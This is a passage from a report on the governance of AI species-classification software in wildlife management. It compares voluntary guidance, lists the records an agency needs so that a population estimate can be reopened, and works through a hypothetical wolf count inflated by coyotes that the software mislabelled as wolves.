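| Ammar and colleagues | Testing, documentation and access for auditors | Researchers, agencies, funders, journals and policymakers | Funders, journals or agencies could refuse the work, if they adopt the rules |
| *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* | Protection for the people AI affects | Practitioners, funders and charities | Nothing, unless a funder makes it a condition |
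| Kendall-Bar and colleagues | Skills and shared resources | Ecologists and those who train them | Nothing |

No authority enforces any of the three, and the Mammal Society's five steps are also voluntary. The US approval scheme for bat software comes closer to a requirement, because landowners and builders who want their surveys accepted have a reason to use an approved program. Other agencies could create the same incentive by refusing population estimates submitted without their error rates and software version.

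### The records that let someone reopen a decision

None of these duties means much if nobody can reconstruct the estimate. An agency needs to keep six things:

| Record | What it allows someone to find out |
|---|---|
| The original data, including a random sample of what the software rejected | Whether the software missed or mislabelled animals |
| The versions and settings of the classifier and the population model | Whether an update changed the figure |
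| The threshold, with the date and the name of the person who chose it | Whether someone moved it after seeing the result |
| A review log of who checked which records, what they changed and whether they could see the software's label | Which errors the reviewers had a chance to catch |
| Known errors, including error rates by species and site, doubtful assumptions, and critics' objections with the agency's replies | What the agency knew when it decided |
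| The name of the official who decided, with the reasons | Who has to explain the decision and reconsider it |

In the hypothetical case, an outsider with these records could check a sample of the "wolf" images, find the coyotes among them and run the model again. The estimate would fall from 524 to 494, below the plan's threshold for hunting. Without the records, critics could say only that 524 seemed high, and the agency could reply that the critics had no better figure.

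The agency should also decide in advance what will reopen a decision. One rule would require the named official to reconsider whenever a correction moves the estimate across a limit in the management plan, and to suspend the hunt in the meantime if the corrected figure is below that limit. The official should also reconsider when a correction shows that a restriction was unnecessary. The rule should set a fixed deadline, because a hunting season may last only a few months, while the Finnish wolf case took four years. Where a commission decides by vote, the record should show how each member voted and which scientist signed the briefing.

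Keeping everything can be expensive. At one megabyte each, Idaho's ten million photographs a year would take up about ten terabytes. Ammar and colleagues warn against storing more data than a project needs, and the British Bat Survey keeps only selected audio. An agency that cannot afford to keep every image could keep all those labelled as the species in question or its look-alikes, plus a random 100,000 of the rest. The random sample would take up only about a tenth of a terabyte. The agency should draw it before deleting anything, because nobody can check deleted images for animals the software missed.

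Some records are too sensitive to publish in full because the exact location of a den or nest could help poachers. The agency can blur the coordinates in the public version and give the full data to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.
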